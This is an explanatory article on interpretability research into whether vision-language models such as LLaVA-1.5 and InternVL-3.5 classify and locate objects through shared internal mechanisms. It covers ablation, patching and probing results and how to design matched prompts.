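# Do vision-language models use the same internal mechanisms to classify objects and to locate them?

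## How a vision-language model names and locates an object

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text as output. It may reply "dog" when asked what a photograph contains, and give four numbers that mark out a rectangle when asked where the dog is. Many older computer-vision systems have a separate output for each of those answers, whereas a VLM uses one network and gives both as text. Researchers cannot tell from this design alone how far the two answers depend on the same internal parts, so they have to find out by experiment.

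### From pixels to a text answer

Many VLMs have three components. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a small projector converts those vectors into a format the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question and generates the answer. LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) is an old model, but its design is about as simple as this kind of VLM can be. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) uses it as a baseline because each image patch becomes exactly one token.

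The software first resizes a square photograph of a dog on grass to 336 × 336 pixels. The vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, was trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides the photograph into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and in each layer the vector for a patch can take in information from every other patch. The final vector for a patch therefore describes the patch in its surroundings, and some information about the dog may well be in the vectors for patches of grass.

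Each of these vectors holds 1,024 numbers. The projector, a two-layer network, converts each vector into an image token of the length that the language model uses for words (4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters and 5,120 in the version with 13 billion). The language model, Vicuna, then passes the image tokens and the text through its layers (32 in the smaller version). According to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, the language model contains more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

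Vicuna receives the image tokens row by row, then the tokens of the question (the query tokens), and then writes its answer one token at a time. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the image tokens cannot draw on the question that follows them. If the image and the text before it stay the same, each of the 576 image tokens has the same values at a given layer whether the question asks what the object is or where it is. Any difference between the two tasks must therefore arise in the query and answer tokens, from what they take from the image tokens.

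InternVL-3.5, the other model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues study, has the same three components but a more complicated token grid. It processes a small version of the whole picture alongside enlarged tiles of it, then merges every 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, leaving 16 × 16 tokens for each view. A single dog can therefore occupy tokens in several views.

### One picture, two questions

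For the classification task, Schaumlöffel and colleagues prompt the model with "List all objects in the image", followed by the category names of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For localisation the prompt is "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the dog", or of whatever the object happens to be. A bounding box is an upright rectangle that fits tightly around an object. Suppose the right answers for the photograph are

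- "dog"
- "[0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75]"

The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box as fractions of the picture's width and height. This box covers the middle half of the picture in both directions, which is rows and columns 7 to 18 of LLaVA's grid, or 144 image tokens. The language model receives the image as a sequence, in which these tokens form twelve runs of twelve with twelve background tokens between one run and the next. It has to recover the rectangle from those runs.

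Researchers score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and the true box share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = overlap ÷ (area of predicted box + area of true box − overlap)

If the model outputs "[0.375, 0.25, 0.875, 0.75]", its box is the right size but three patches too far to the right. The predicted and correct boxes each cover 144 patches and share 9 × 12 = 108 of them. Together they cover 144 + 144 − 108 = 180 patches, so the IoU is 108 ÷ 180 = 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

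Whether 0.6 counts as correct depends on the threshold. Schaumlöffel and colleagues average the success rates at three thresholds, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so this answer would score a third of a point. The classification answer scores a full point if the word "dog" appears anywhere in the reply and zero otherwise.

### Classification, localisation and detection

Classification means saying which kind of object is present, and localisation means saying where a named object is. Object detection combines the two for every object in an image. If the photograph also showed a ball and a second dog, a detector would have to return three boxes, each labelled with its class.

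The localisation prompt contains the word "dog", so the model does not have to come up with the name, but it does have to match the name to a region of the picture. That matching may draw on much of what classification needs. Computer-vision researchers have long studied a closely related task called referring expression comprehension, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shikra*, describe as finding the object that a phrase picks out. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, instead have models give the location as a word such as "top" or "left". This is much less precise than a box, and a model may not produce both kinds of answer in the same way.

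An early test by Chen and colleagues suggested that a model could talk competently about pictures with almost no ability to locate things in them. They divided each of 2,400 pictures into quarters and asked the original LLaVA-13B which quarter held a named object. It was right 25.96% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The multiple-choice format may explain part of that failure, since Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA did poorly on benchmarks that call for short answers.

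Of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction-tuning samples, 134,000 come from RefCOCO and Visual Genome, two datasets that pair image regions with descriptions. For these samples, Liu and colleagues chose at random whether to ask the model to describe a given region or to give the box coordinates for a given description. Because the model learned both tasks from the same kind of data, there is some reason to expect them to share internal mechanisms.

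### Why a single decoder raises the question

In a conventional object detector the division between the two tasks is visible in the design. A large shared network, the backbone, extracts features from the image, and a smaller part on top of it, the head, produces the outputs. For each candidate rectangle *P*, a Faster R-CNN detector learns by reducing the sum of two errors, which Song, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting the Sibling Head in Object Detector*, write in this form:

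error = *L*cls(*C*(*f*(*F*, *P*)), *y*) + *L*loc(*R*(*f*(*F*, *P*)), *B*)

Here *F* stands for the backbone's features and *f* for further processing that both tasks share. The tasks differ only in the last step, where *C* gives the class and *R* gives the box. Training compares these outputs with the true class *y* and the true box *B*, respectively.

Detectors differ in how much of the head classification and localization share. *Rethinking Classification and Localization for Object Detection* (2019) reports that most two-stage detectors at the time used one head for both tasks, and proposes using two. The current detector YOLO26 has a shared backbone and a head with separate branches for class probabilities and box coordinates (*YOLO26*, 2026).

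There is good reason to separate classification from localization at some stage, because sliding the candidate rectangle slightly to the left should leave the class as "dog" but change the correction to the box. Song and colleagues tested where to separate them. Their ordinary detector, with a shared head, reached an average precision of 36.1 on COCO (the usual detection score, which rewards correct classes and tight boxes together). Separate heads on a shared backbone raised this to 37.3. Splitting the backbone as well lowered it to between 20.3 and 22.3, even though the split networks had more parameters. That detector therefore worked best with shared early processing and separate final steps. This result shows what trains well in one kind of network, but it does not establish that a VLM learns the same arrangement on its own.

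A model like LLaVA-1.5 writes an object's coordinates as ordinary text because, as *Show Me the Answer* (2026) explains, such models have no box-regression head (a separate branch for predicting boxes). Every layer and attention head in the language model is available for both naming and locating the object. Training may have led the model to use the same layers and heads for both tasks, or to use different ones for each in a way that a diagram of the architecture would not show.

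### Looking inside the language model

Each layer of the language model updates each token's vector in two ways. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector *h* of a token after layer *l* is

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

The term *a* is the information that attention brings to the token from other tokens, and *f* is the output of a feed-forward step that works on each token separately. Attention consists of several heads in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens available to it, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds the result to the token's vector. Heads are the only parts of the language model that carry information from one token to another, so information about the dog has to pass through at least one head to get from the image tokens to the answer. Most of the evidence about which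 parts matter comes from four methods.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. To ablate an image token, Neo and colleagues replace its vector with an average over 50,000 ImageNet pictures, which erases what is specific to this picture while keeping the vector within the range that the language model normally receives. To ablate a head, researchers can set its output to zero. A sharp fall in accuracy is evidence that the model needed the part, provided that removing an equal number of random tokens or heads lowers accuracy much less. Ablation does not show what the part contributed. It may have carried the dog's position, or it may only have helped format the answer in brackets. If accuracy holds up, the part may still contribute when it is present, because another part may have taken over its role during the ablation.

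Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that leaves the tokens in place but stops chosen tokens from drawing on chosen others in chosen layers. It sets the corresponding entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, so the weights for those connections become zero and the remaining weights increase to keep the sum at one. If accuracy collapses when the query tokens cannot draw on the dog's tokens in layers 10 to 14, the model needed that connection in those layers. However, the knockout doesn't remove information that crossed in earlier layers, and information may still reach the same destination through other tokens. Salazar and colleagues found that when they blocked the direct connection from the image tokens to the final token, models could still answer by way of the query tokens. A knockout can therefore show what a model is able to do without a connection, but not show how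 the model ordinarily uses it.

Activation patching tests the model under conditions closer to ordinary use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the internal values of some component from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match the run they came from. To study left and right, Salazar and colleagues pair a photograph with its mirror image and keep the question the same. Their restoration score is the rise in the probability of the mirror image's answer, as a share of the largest rise expected. If "right" has a probability of 0.05 for the original photograph and 0.95 for the mirrored one, and patching lifts it from 0.05 to 0.77, the score is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8. A high score means that the copied values were enough to move the answer, though other components may hold the same information. The result also depends on how the two pictures differ, so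 comparing mirror images can reveal a lot about how the model tells left from right but not how it recognizes a dog.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, without interfering with the model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained one for each layer, on 50,000 pictures, to predict the row and column of every image token. If a probe succeeds on new pictures, the vectors contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the vectors may still contain the property in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

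### Senses in which two tasks can share a mechanism

These methods examine different things, and "the same mechanism" can mean any of them. Classification and localisation may depend on the same image tokens, so that erasing the dog's 144 tokens ruins both answers. They may use the same layers, but this is a loose kind of sharing, because each layer contains many heads and the two tasks could use different ones. Sharing the same heads is a stricter claim, although a head could still pass on different information for each question.

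Two tasks may also share a route. Information about the dog can go straight from the image tokens to the last token before the answer, or it can go through the query tokens first. The route can vary even within a single task. Salazar and colleagues found that localisation took the direct route for drawings of coloured shapes and went through the query tokens for photographs.

Finally, one task may use the other's result. For example, a model might first identify which tokens belong to a dog and then work out where they are. Damage to the classification mechanism would then also break localisation, but damage to the later steps could leave the model still able to name the dog. The two tasks could be linked in this way and still share few of their most important heads, which is roughly what Schaumlöffel and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. Counting the shared heads would not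 reveal this dependence. Researchers who only ablated heads could mistake two largely different sets for one.

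## Building a fair pair of classification and localisation tasks

The attention heads that researchers identify as important for classification or localisation depend on the prompts, images and scoring they choose. If the two prompts differ in wording or answer format as well as in task, researchers may find different heads and wrongly conclude that the model classifies and locates objects by separate mechanisms (false separation). If both prompts ask for the same kind of answer, heads that only help to write that answer may be identified for both tasks (false sharing).

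### How a poor match misleads

In text-only language models, variants of a single task can easily look as if they use separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took four simple tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box, and wrote variants of each that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the task. For each variant they looked for a circuit, a small set of model components that together cause a given behaviour, and then tried it on another variant. Each circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Even in those 43, the median Jaccard overlap (the connections that two circuits share, divided by the connections in either) was 0.54. This figure is for connections, so it is not directly comparable to an overlap between heads, but a similar overlap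 between classification and localisation would be weak evidence for two mechanisms.

Part of the reason may be that different heads can do the same job. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, two different heads carry almost the same signal, each for a different sentence template of the same task. The paper also describes a head that matters for both templates but receives very different input in each. Counting shared heads can therefore understate or overstate how much two mechanisms have in common.

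Giving the classification and localisation tasks the same answer format could inflate the overlap between their circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked three VLMs the same question about either a picture or a text with the same content. They required one-word answers and aligned the prompts so that each position held the same type of token. The circuits for pictures and for text overlapped by 0.12 across the question and by 0.38 at the last token, where the model produces its answer, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 1 is a perfect match. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the higher figure to components that promote the same answer in both cases. If a classification prompt and a localisation prompt both call for "yes", some of the heads they share may only promote that word.

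For the photograph of the dog, the two answers differ greatly in length and format. "Dog" takes a token or two, while the box "[0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75]" takes about twenty if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Of those, only the eight decimal digits depend much on where the dog is. Heads that help write decimals would look specific to localisation, even if the model used them just as much to write prices. Each coordinate also depends on the ones before it, since a model that has already written the left edge can partly predict the right edge from the usual size of a dog.

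Difficulty can also make the tasks look more separate than they are. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks by instruction and by example. On average, 73% of the heads whose output describes the task in words were the same for both styles. An earlier study had found mostly different heads, but it looked for a different kind of task signal. The shared heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly. A head that both classification and localisation use might therefore rank high for the easier task but too low to be counted for the harder one.

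Two tasks can differ in difficulty even when they use the same pictures. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) placed a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant from COCO photographs each in every cell of a 9 × 9 grid. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, named the animal correctly in 91% of the scenes but picked the right one of nine positions in only 37%. The number of options explains part of this gap, since guessing would be right 33% of the time for the animal and 11% for the position. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the scores are (91 − 33) ÷ 67 = 0.87 and (37 − 11) ÷ 89 = 0.29, so a large gap remains.

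The prompts may also differ in whether they name the object. If only the localisation prompt names it, attention heads that match words to image regions may look specific to localisation, even though a classification prompt that named the object might need them too.

### The COCO pictures and their scoring

Schaumlöffel and colleagues start from COCO's validation pictures, which none of their models had trained on. They use a semi-automatic procedure from earlier work to correct label errors, such as missing objects and coarse outlines. They then discard objects that fill less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the picture, and pictures with a side shorter than 200 pixels. In a square picture, the remaining objects cover the equivalent of about 2 to 346 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens.

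If a picture shows two dogs, "the dog" has two correct boxes, so the researchers keep a query only if the picture contains a single instance of that class. The picture can also contain objects of other classes, so one showing two dogs and a ball is still usable for the ball. These filters leave 6,403 objects in 3,560 pictures.

Both prompts contain the word "dog", because the classification prompt lists all 80 of COCO's category names. The two scores are on different scales, so it is hard to compare the tasks' difficulty. LLaVA-1.5 7B scores 35.3% for localisation and 58.1% for classification, and InternVL-3.5 8B scores 72.6% and 83.3%. A box with an IoU of 0.6 earns only a third of a point, so LLaVA may roughly locate many more than 35.3% of the objects. But a model could score 100% for classification by listing all 80 categories for every picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B also scores lower for localisation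 than for classification on Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs, with 52.4% and 73.4%.

### Objects that models report from context

A model may answer "dog" because the picture shows a lead and a food bowl. The answer would count as correct, but researchers who searched for the attention heads that produced it would find heads used to guess the object from its surroundings.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured this with POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" for 97% of pictures that contained the object. It still did so for 87% after the researchers blacked out the object's pixels, which leaves a silhouette that may give the object away, and for 71% after they blacked out its whole bounding box, which hides the silhouette too. When they replaced the object with an unrelated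 one, LLaVA answered "yes" 63% of the time, and five newer models did so 27% to 50% of the time. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test of ten more recent models, five proprietary and five open, reports that they often describe an essential part of an object as visible after its removal.

To control for such guesses, Schaumlöffel and colleagues use the inpainting program LaMa to make a copy of each picture with the target object replaced by plausible background. They keep an object only if the model identifies it in the original but not in the copy. Different objects pass for each model, so they use only those that pass for all three. This leaves 2,248 objects in 1,720 pictures, or 35% of the earlier set.

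This is a strong control for classification, but it changes which objects the results cover. Objects that usually appear in a telltale setting, such as a computer mouse beside a keyboard, are probably the most likely to be removed. Because the filter keeps only objects that every model identified, the classification baseline should also be 100%. The reported baselines are much lower, perhaps because the filter used a different prompt from the main experiments.

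The filter does not check whether a model can guess the box. Photographers often put their subject in the middle, and the dog's correct box is the middle half of the picture. Researchers could measure lucky guesses by asking for the dog's box in the copy without a dog and scoring the reply against the original box.

The copy may also differ from the original by more than the missing dog. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, had diffusion models redraw the centre of photographs and found that the captions changed too. In one case "a blue and white plane" became "a blue truck with a tail". In a separate vision encoder, attention shifted more inside the redrawn area than outside it. LaMa, however, is not a diffusion model, and filling in background may disturb a picture less than redrawing its subject. (Schaumlöffel and colleagues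 call their inpainting model "diffusion-based" when describing the head-level analysis, so it is not entirely clear which program they used there.) Traces of the inpainting might also reveal where the dog had been. A useful check would be to inpaint an equal area of background, leave the dog in place, and see whether the model's answers stay the same.

### Listing objects or answering yes or no

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tried a simpler classification prompt, "Is there a dog in the image?", and compared it with the list prompt on the copies without the object. The three models reported the missing object in 56% to 70% of cases with the yes/no prompt and in 27% to 45% with the list prompt. The rate with the list prompt is still high, but the researchers chose that prompt for their main experiments.

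For the analysis of individual heads, however, they went back to the yes/no prompt, because it puts the answer in a single token. A model can list objects in any order, so the probability of "dog" at any one point in the list is a noisy measure. They argue that false positives do little harm here because each picture is compared with its own copy. That is reasonable for a general tendency to say "yes", which affects both versions and should largely cancel out.

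But the yes/no prompt tests something narrower than classification, because the model only has to check whether a named class is present. It does not have to choose "dog" over "cat", and it never writes the object's name. This analysis could therefore miss a head that selects the right name, even if that head matters a great deal for the list prompt. The study's "classification" heads are heads for checking presence, while its results on image tokens come from the list prompt.

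The change removes one confound, because both prompts now name a single object. But it increases the difference in answer length, because one answer is a single token and the other is a whole box. The researchers exclude brackets and other fixed tokens from the box's score, which helps, but the comparison is still between a word and a series of digits.

### Making both answers one word

Salazar and colleagues avoid much of this by requiring a one-word answer in both tasks. They use 400 synthetic pictures for each task, each showing a single coloured shape at the top, bottom, left or right of a white background. The model answers either "What is the shape of the object in the image?" or a question such as "Where is the circle in the image?" Each question has four possible answers. The multiple-choice prompt lists them, while the open prompt only includes an instruction to answer in a single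 word.

Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model in the study, gets 100% on both tasks with either version. When a black image replaces the picture, it scores 24.5% for shape and 24.0% for position, which is about chance. The synthetic tasks are therefore well matched in length, chance level and accuracy, and the model cannot do them from the prompt alone. They still differ in whether the prompt names the object.

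The perfect score for position in the open version is based on comparing the probabilities of only the four allowed words. Without this restriction, the model would have written "center" for 184 of the 400 pictures and never "top" or "bottom". It ranked the correct word above the other three every time, so information about the position was available. But an experiment on how the model reaches the word "top" would be about a word that it would not have written.

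The two tasks are less well matched for photographs. The recognition set has 146 COCO pictures with questions like "What is the person holding?", while the localisation set has 3,407 pictures from COCO and Visual Genome. On the open prompts, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 97.9% for recognition and 55.7% for localisation. Listing the options raises localisation to 72.1%. To limit the effect of difficulty in their patching experiments, Salazar and colleagues use only pairs of pictures for which the model answers correctly both times. This is stricter for localisation than the filter in the COCO study, which does not require a correct box. Their results also show that format matters apart from difficulty. For recognition, listing the options changed the route by which visual information reached the answer, but rewording the question did not.

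### A better-matched set of prompts

A researcher could build a more closely matched pair of tasks from four versions of one photograph, with a dog on the left, a dog on the right, a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Mirroring the photograph changes the side, and pasting a cat over the dog changes the animal. Both tasks use all four versions, and each answer (dog or cat, left or right) is correct for two of them.

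The classification prompt begins "What is the animal in the image?" and the localisation prompt begins "Where is the animal in the image?" The table shows the instruction that follows each question and, in brackets, the correct answer for a dog on the left.

| Change | Classification | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | "Answer only with dog or cat." (dog) | "Answer only with left or right." (left) |
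| No options | "Answer with a single word." (dog) | "Answer with a single word." (left) |
| Same answer tokens | "Answer only with 1 for dog or 2 for cat." (1) | "Answer only with 1 for left or 2 for right." (1) |
| Longer answer | "Answer in a sentence with dog or cat." (The animal is a dog.) | "Answer in a sentence with left or right." (The animal is on the left.) |
| Object named | As in the starting pair | As in the starting pair, but the question is "Where is the dog in the image?" |
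| Box | As in the starting pair | "Answer only with bounding box coordinates." ([0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80]) |

Each row changes one factor from the starting pair, except the row with the box. A box is both longer than a word and in a different format, so it is better to compare it with the sentence. In the row with numbers, the researcher should swap the codes in half the prompts so that "1" does not always go with the dog.

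Each column shows how much the heads for one task change with the prompt. If the heads for "left" and for "1" barely overlap when both answers give the dog's position, the form of the answer accounts for much of the difference. Classification and localisation would have to share clearly fewer heads than two versions of the same task do before the researcher called them separate.

The two tasks also need to be matched for difficulty. Moving the animals towards the middle makes localisation harder, and replacing the cat with a wolf makes classification harder. When accuracy is near 100% on both tasks, difficulty can be compared more finely using the margin that Lan and colleagues use for yes/no questions, which is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and "cat" 0.01, the margin is ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.6. If it gives "left"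 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the margin is about 0.4. Both answers are correct, but a much smaller disturbance would change the second, so an ablation could appear to damage localisation more only because its margin was smaller to begin with.

None of these designs tests full object detection. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ask for a list of objects but check it for only one target, and they ask for one bounding box at a time. The other two studies also ask about the position of one object at a time. A single prompt asking for all the labels and bounding boxes would test detection, but it would be a poor way to find out whether naming and locating have separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues used an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box, the standard search returned one circuit that worked well for both. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box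 questions, where 1 matches the full model, although the circuit for addition alone had scored −0.17 on the box questions.

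## Testing whether both tasks read the same image tokens

At the most basic level, classification and localisation could share a mechanism by using information from the same part of the picture. Suppose the dog fills its bounding box, so its object tokens are 144 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Classification might depend on those 144, and localisation on tokens elsewhere, such as the ones that mark the edges of the picture. Researchers can test this by damaging some tokens and asking the model both questions again.

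### Removing the object's tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues, like Neo and colleagues before them, ablate image tokens by replacing them with an average token as they enter the language model. They count a token as an object token if its patch includes at least one pixel of the object, which gives about 46 tokens per object in LLaVA (8% of the total).

They compare this with removing random tokens and with removing the tokens that matter most according to integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. The table shows the scores as percentages. For the random and high-gradient rows, 8% of the tokens were removed in LLaVA and 16% in InternVL, slightly more than the share that object tokens make up in each model.

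| Tokens removed | LLaVA-1.5 7B, localisation | LLaVA-1.5 7B, classification | InternVL-3.5 8B, localisation | InternVL-3.5 8B, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and a one-token ring around it | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| High-gradient | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |

Removing random tokens lowers performance very little, so the drop comes from losing the object tokens in particular, which shows that both tasks depend on them. The pattern is the same for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and for all three models on Pascal VOC.

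Schaumlöffel and colleagues also conclude that localisation suffers more than classification, with LLaVA-1.5 7B losing 83% of its localisation score and 67% of its classification score. This difference may reflect how easily a model can guess each answer more than how much each task needs the object tokens. A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, but guessing four coordinates is much harder. The dataset's filter should have excluded most guessable objects, but some of the 19% to 33% of classifications that survive the ablation may still be guesses.

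In InternVL, removing the high-gradient tokens hurts localisation nearly as much as removing the object tokens. On Pascal VOC, the localisation score is 27.0% without the high-gradient tokens and 26.4% without the object tokens, while the classification scores are 89.3% and 52.9%. Many high-gradient tokens probably belong to the object, but if some lie outside it, InternVL's localisation depends on more of the image than its classification does.

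The edges of the object also matter. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed only the inner object tokens and kept the outermost ones, LLaVA-1.5 7B still scored 31.7% for localisation and 55.3% for classification. For the dog, this would mean removing 100 tokens and keeping a border of 44. But these averages may overstate how informative the border is, because an object of 3 × 3 tokens loses only one token in this test and a thinner one loses none.

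Also removing a ring of tokens around the object lowers both scores further, even though those patches contain no part of it. The vision encoder has presumably spread some information about the object to them. Neo and colleagues found a larger effect in their earlier study, which tested only whether the model could identify an object. They used 4,318 COCO pictures with fairly small objects. When they removed only the object tokens, LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning 33% of the objects it had previously described. When they also removed the adjacent tokens, the figure was 72%, compared with 2% for a similar number of random tokens. The drop of "over 70%" in their abstract therefore includes the effect of removing tokens around the object.

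In the newer study, removing only the object tokens lowers LLaVA's classification score by two thirds. The one-pixel rule may explain part of the difference, since some edge tokens that Neo and colleagues counted as neighbours probably count as part of the object under this rule. The studies also differ in their prompts and object sizes.

Both studies also tested whether the language model relies on a summary of the whole picture. Vision transformers sometimes store global information in a few background tokens with unusually large values, called register tokens. Removing these tokens barely changed LLaVA's scores (35.1% for localisation and 59.5% for classification), so neither task seems to depend on such a summary.

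### Copying and shuffling the object's tokens

An ablation shows that localisation needs the object tokens, but it doesn't show how the model turns them into a box. Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose a mechanism they call containerization, in which the language model treats the object tokens as a group and takes the box from the group's outer edges. Under this proposal, the arrangement of the tokens inside the group makes little difference.

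To test this, they replaced the background tokens around an object with copies of the object's own tokens, chosen at random. For the dog, adding one ring of 52 copies turns the 12 × 12 block into a 14 × 14 block. An eye might end up below a paw, so the enlarged region does not look like a larger dog. If the account is right, the model should still move each edge of the box outwards by one patch, from [0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75] to about [0.21, 0.21, 0.79, 0.79].

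The boxes of all three models grew in this way. With one ring of copies, the predictions best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and with two rings, they best matched the true box enlarged by two tokens on each side. Small objects probably provide most of this evidence. If the copies around the dog didn't affect the model's prediction, its original box would still have an IoU of 144 ÷ 196 = 0.73 with the enlarged box and pass two of the three thresholds. For an object of 3 × 3 tokens, the IoU would be only 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36, which fails all three.

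In the second test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues keep the object's outline and shuffle the tokens inside it. They compare this with shuffling every token in the image.

| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B, localisation | LLaVA-1.5 7B, classification | InternVL-3.5 8B, localisation | InternVL-3.5 8B, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Inside the object | 35.3 | 58.4 | 37.7 | 83.2 |
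| Whole picture | 1.9 | 62.4 | 4.7 | 81.2 |

The arrangement inside the object doesn't affect localisation in LLaVA-1.5 7B, as containerization predicts, and the 13B version loses less than two points. But InternVL loses almost half its score. The paper says that localisation "drops only slightly" under this shuffle, which is fair for LLaVA but not for InternVL.

InternVL's score may have dropped partly because the model places the edges of a box more precisely than to the nearest token. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels of a view, and a token at the dog's left edge might encode that the dog fills only the right half of that area. Shuffling would put that information in the wrong place, and many boxes would then fail the strictest threshold, an IoU of 0.9. But losing every success at 0.9 would lower the score by at most 72.6 ÷ 3 = 24.2 points, because the success rate at 0.9 cannot be higher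 than the average over the three thresholds, which is 72.6%. The score fell by 34.9 points, so some boxes must also have fallen below 0.7.

InternVL may therefore use the arrangement of an object's parts to determine its extent. If the shuffle also moved tokens between the small view of the whole picture and the enlarged tiles, it would have mixed two scales, and the result would be weaker evidence about containerization. Either way, the copying test supports containerization in all three models, but the shuffling test supports it only in LLaVA.

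Shuffling all the image tokens after the vision encoder reveals a much larger difference between the two tasks. The language model receives the same vectors in a different order, and it can still identify a dog but can almost never locate it. Classification can therefore work without the order of the object tokens, but localisation needs it. The VLM may still use shape to name objects, because the vision encoder processed the picture before the tokens were shuffled.

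### How the tokens of one object might belong together

For containerization to work, the model needs some way to tell that an ear and a tail are parts of the same object. Part of this information may come from the vision encoder. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to take the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches and estimate the probability that they belong to one object:

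probability = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)

The probe learns the matrix *W* and the number *b*, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probe multiplies the features in *x* by those in *y*, it can detect a relation between the patches that a weighted sum of their separate features would miss.

The probe correctly judged whether two patches belonged to the same object for 90.2% of pairs with DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained on images without captions, and for 82.9% with a CLIP encoder of the kind LLaVA uses. Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6% of pairs, and a cut-off on the distance between the two vectors would be right for 77.2%. CLIP's vectors therefore contain some information about which patches belong together, but the probe's advantage over the distance cut-off is fairly small.

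Li and colleagues also ran DINOv2-Large on a picture of two identical red cars. Its middle layers distinguished the cars, but its later layers increasingly grouped patches by class. If CLIP behaves similarly, a language model that receives vectors from the end of the encoder might not represent two dogs separately. The COCO experiments cannot test this, because they include only objects that are the only one of their class in the picture.

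Some evidence suggests that the grouping information has a function. When Li and colleagues shuffled that part of the vectors between patches in DINOv2-Large, a segmentation score fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. But they studied encoders without a language model, and they say they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on other tasks. A VLM may still group tokens mostly by matching each one to the word "dog" in the prompt.

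### InternVL's global and local views

InternVL receives a small version of the whole picture, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the global view, and enlarged tiles of the picture, which they call the local views. They removed the object tokens from one kind of view at a time to test whether classifying and locating objects depend on different views.

| Object tokens removed from | Fall in localisation (points) | Fall in classification (points) |
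|---|---|---|
| Local views | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Global view | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Both | 61.4 | 50.1 |

Localisation depends much more on the global view, which makes sense because a box describes a position in the whole picture. To get that position from a tile, the model would also have to work out where the tile belongs. For classification, each view can largely replace the other, and the score collapses only when the object is missing from both. The two views therefore look redundant for classification, although the paper describes them as synergistic "rather than redundant".

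The effect also depends on the object's size. Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that for small objects, removing the global object tokens reduces localisation by 64.8%, and removing the local ones reduces it by 54.3%. For large objects, removing the global tokens reduces localisation by 26.1%, but removing the local tokens can improve it slightly. Enlarged tiles presumably help most when an object covers only a few tokens in the global view.

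The figures for small objects may be noisy because the group probably contains few objects. An object counts as small if its box covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, but the study excludes objects that fill less than 0.4% of the image. If both measurements refer to the original image, a small object can be included only if the image has fewer than 256,000 pixels. A common image size in COCO is 640 × 480, or 307,200 pixels.

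### Where the language model gets position from

Localisation fails when the image tokens are in the wrong order, but a model could get a token's position from two sources. The vision encoder might encode the position in the token itself, or the language model might compute it from the token's place in the sequence. In LLaVA, the dog's top-left token is number 151 in the sequence and the token directly below it is number 175. A language model that has learned that each row has 24 tokens can calculate the row and column of both.

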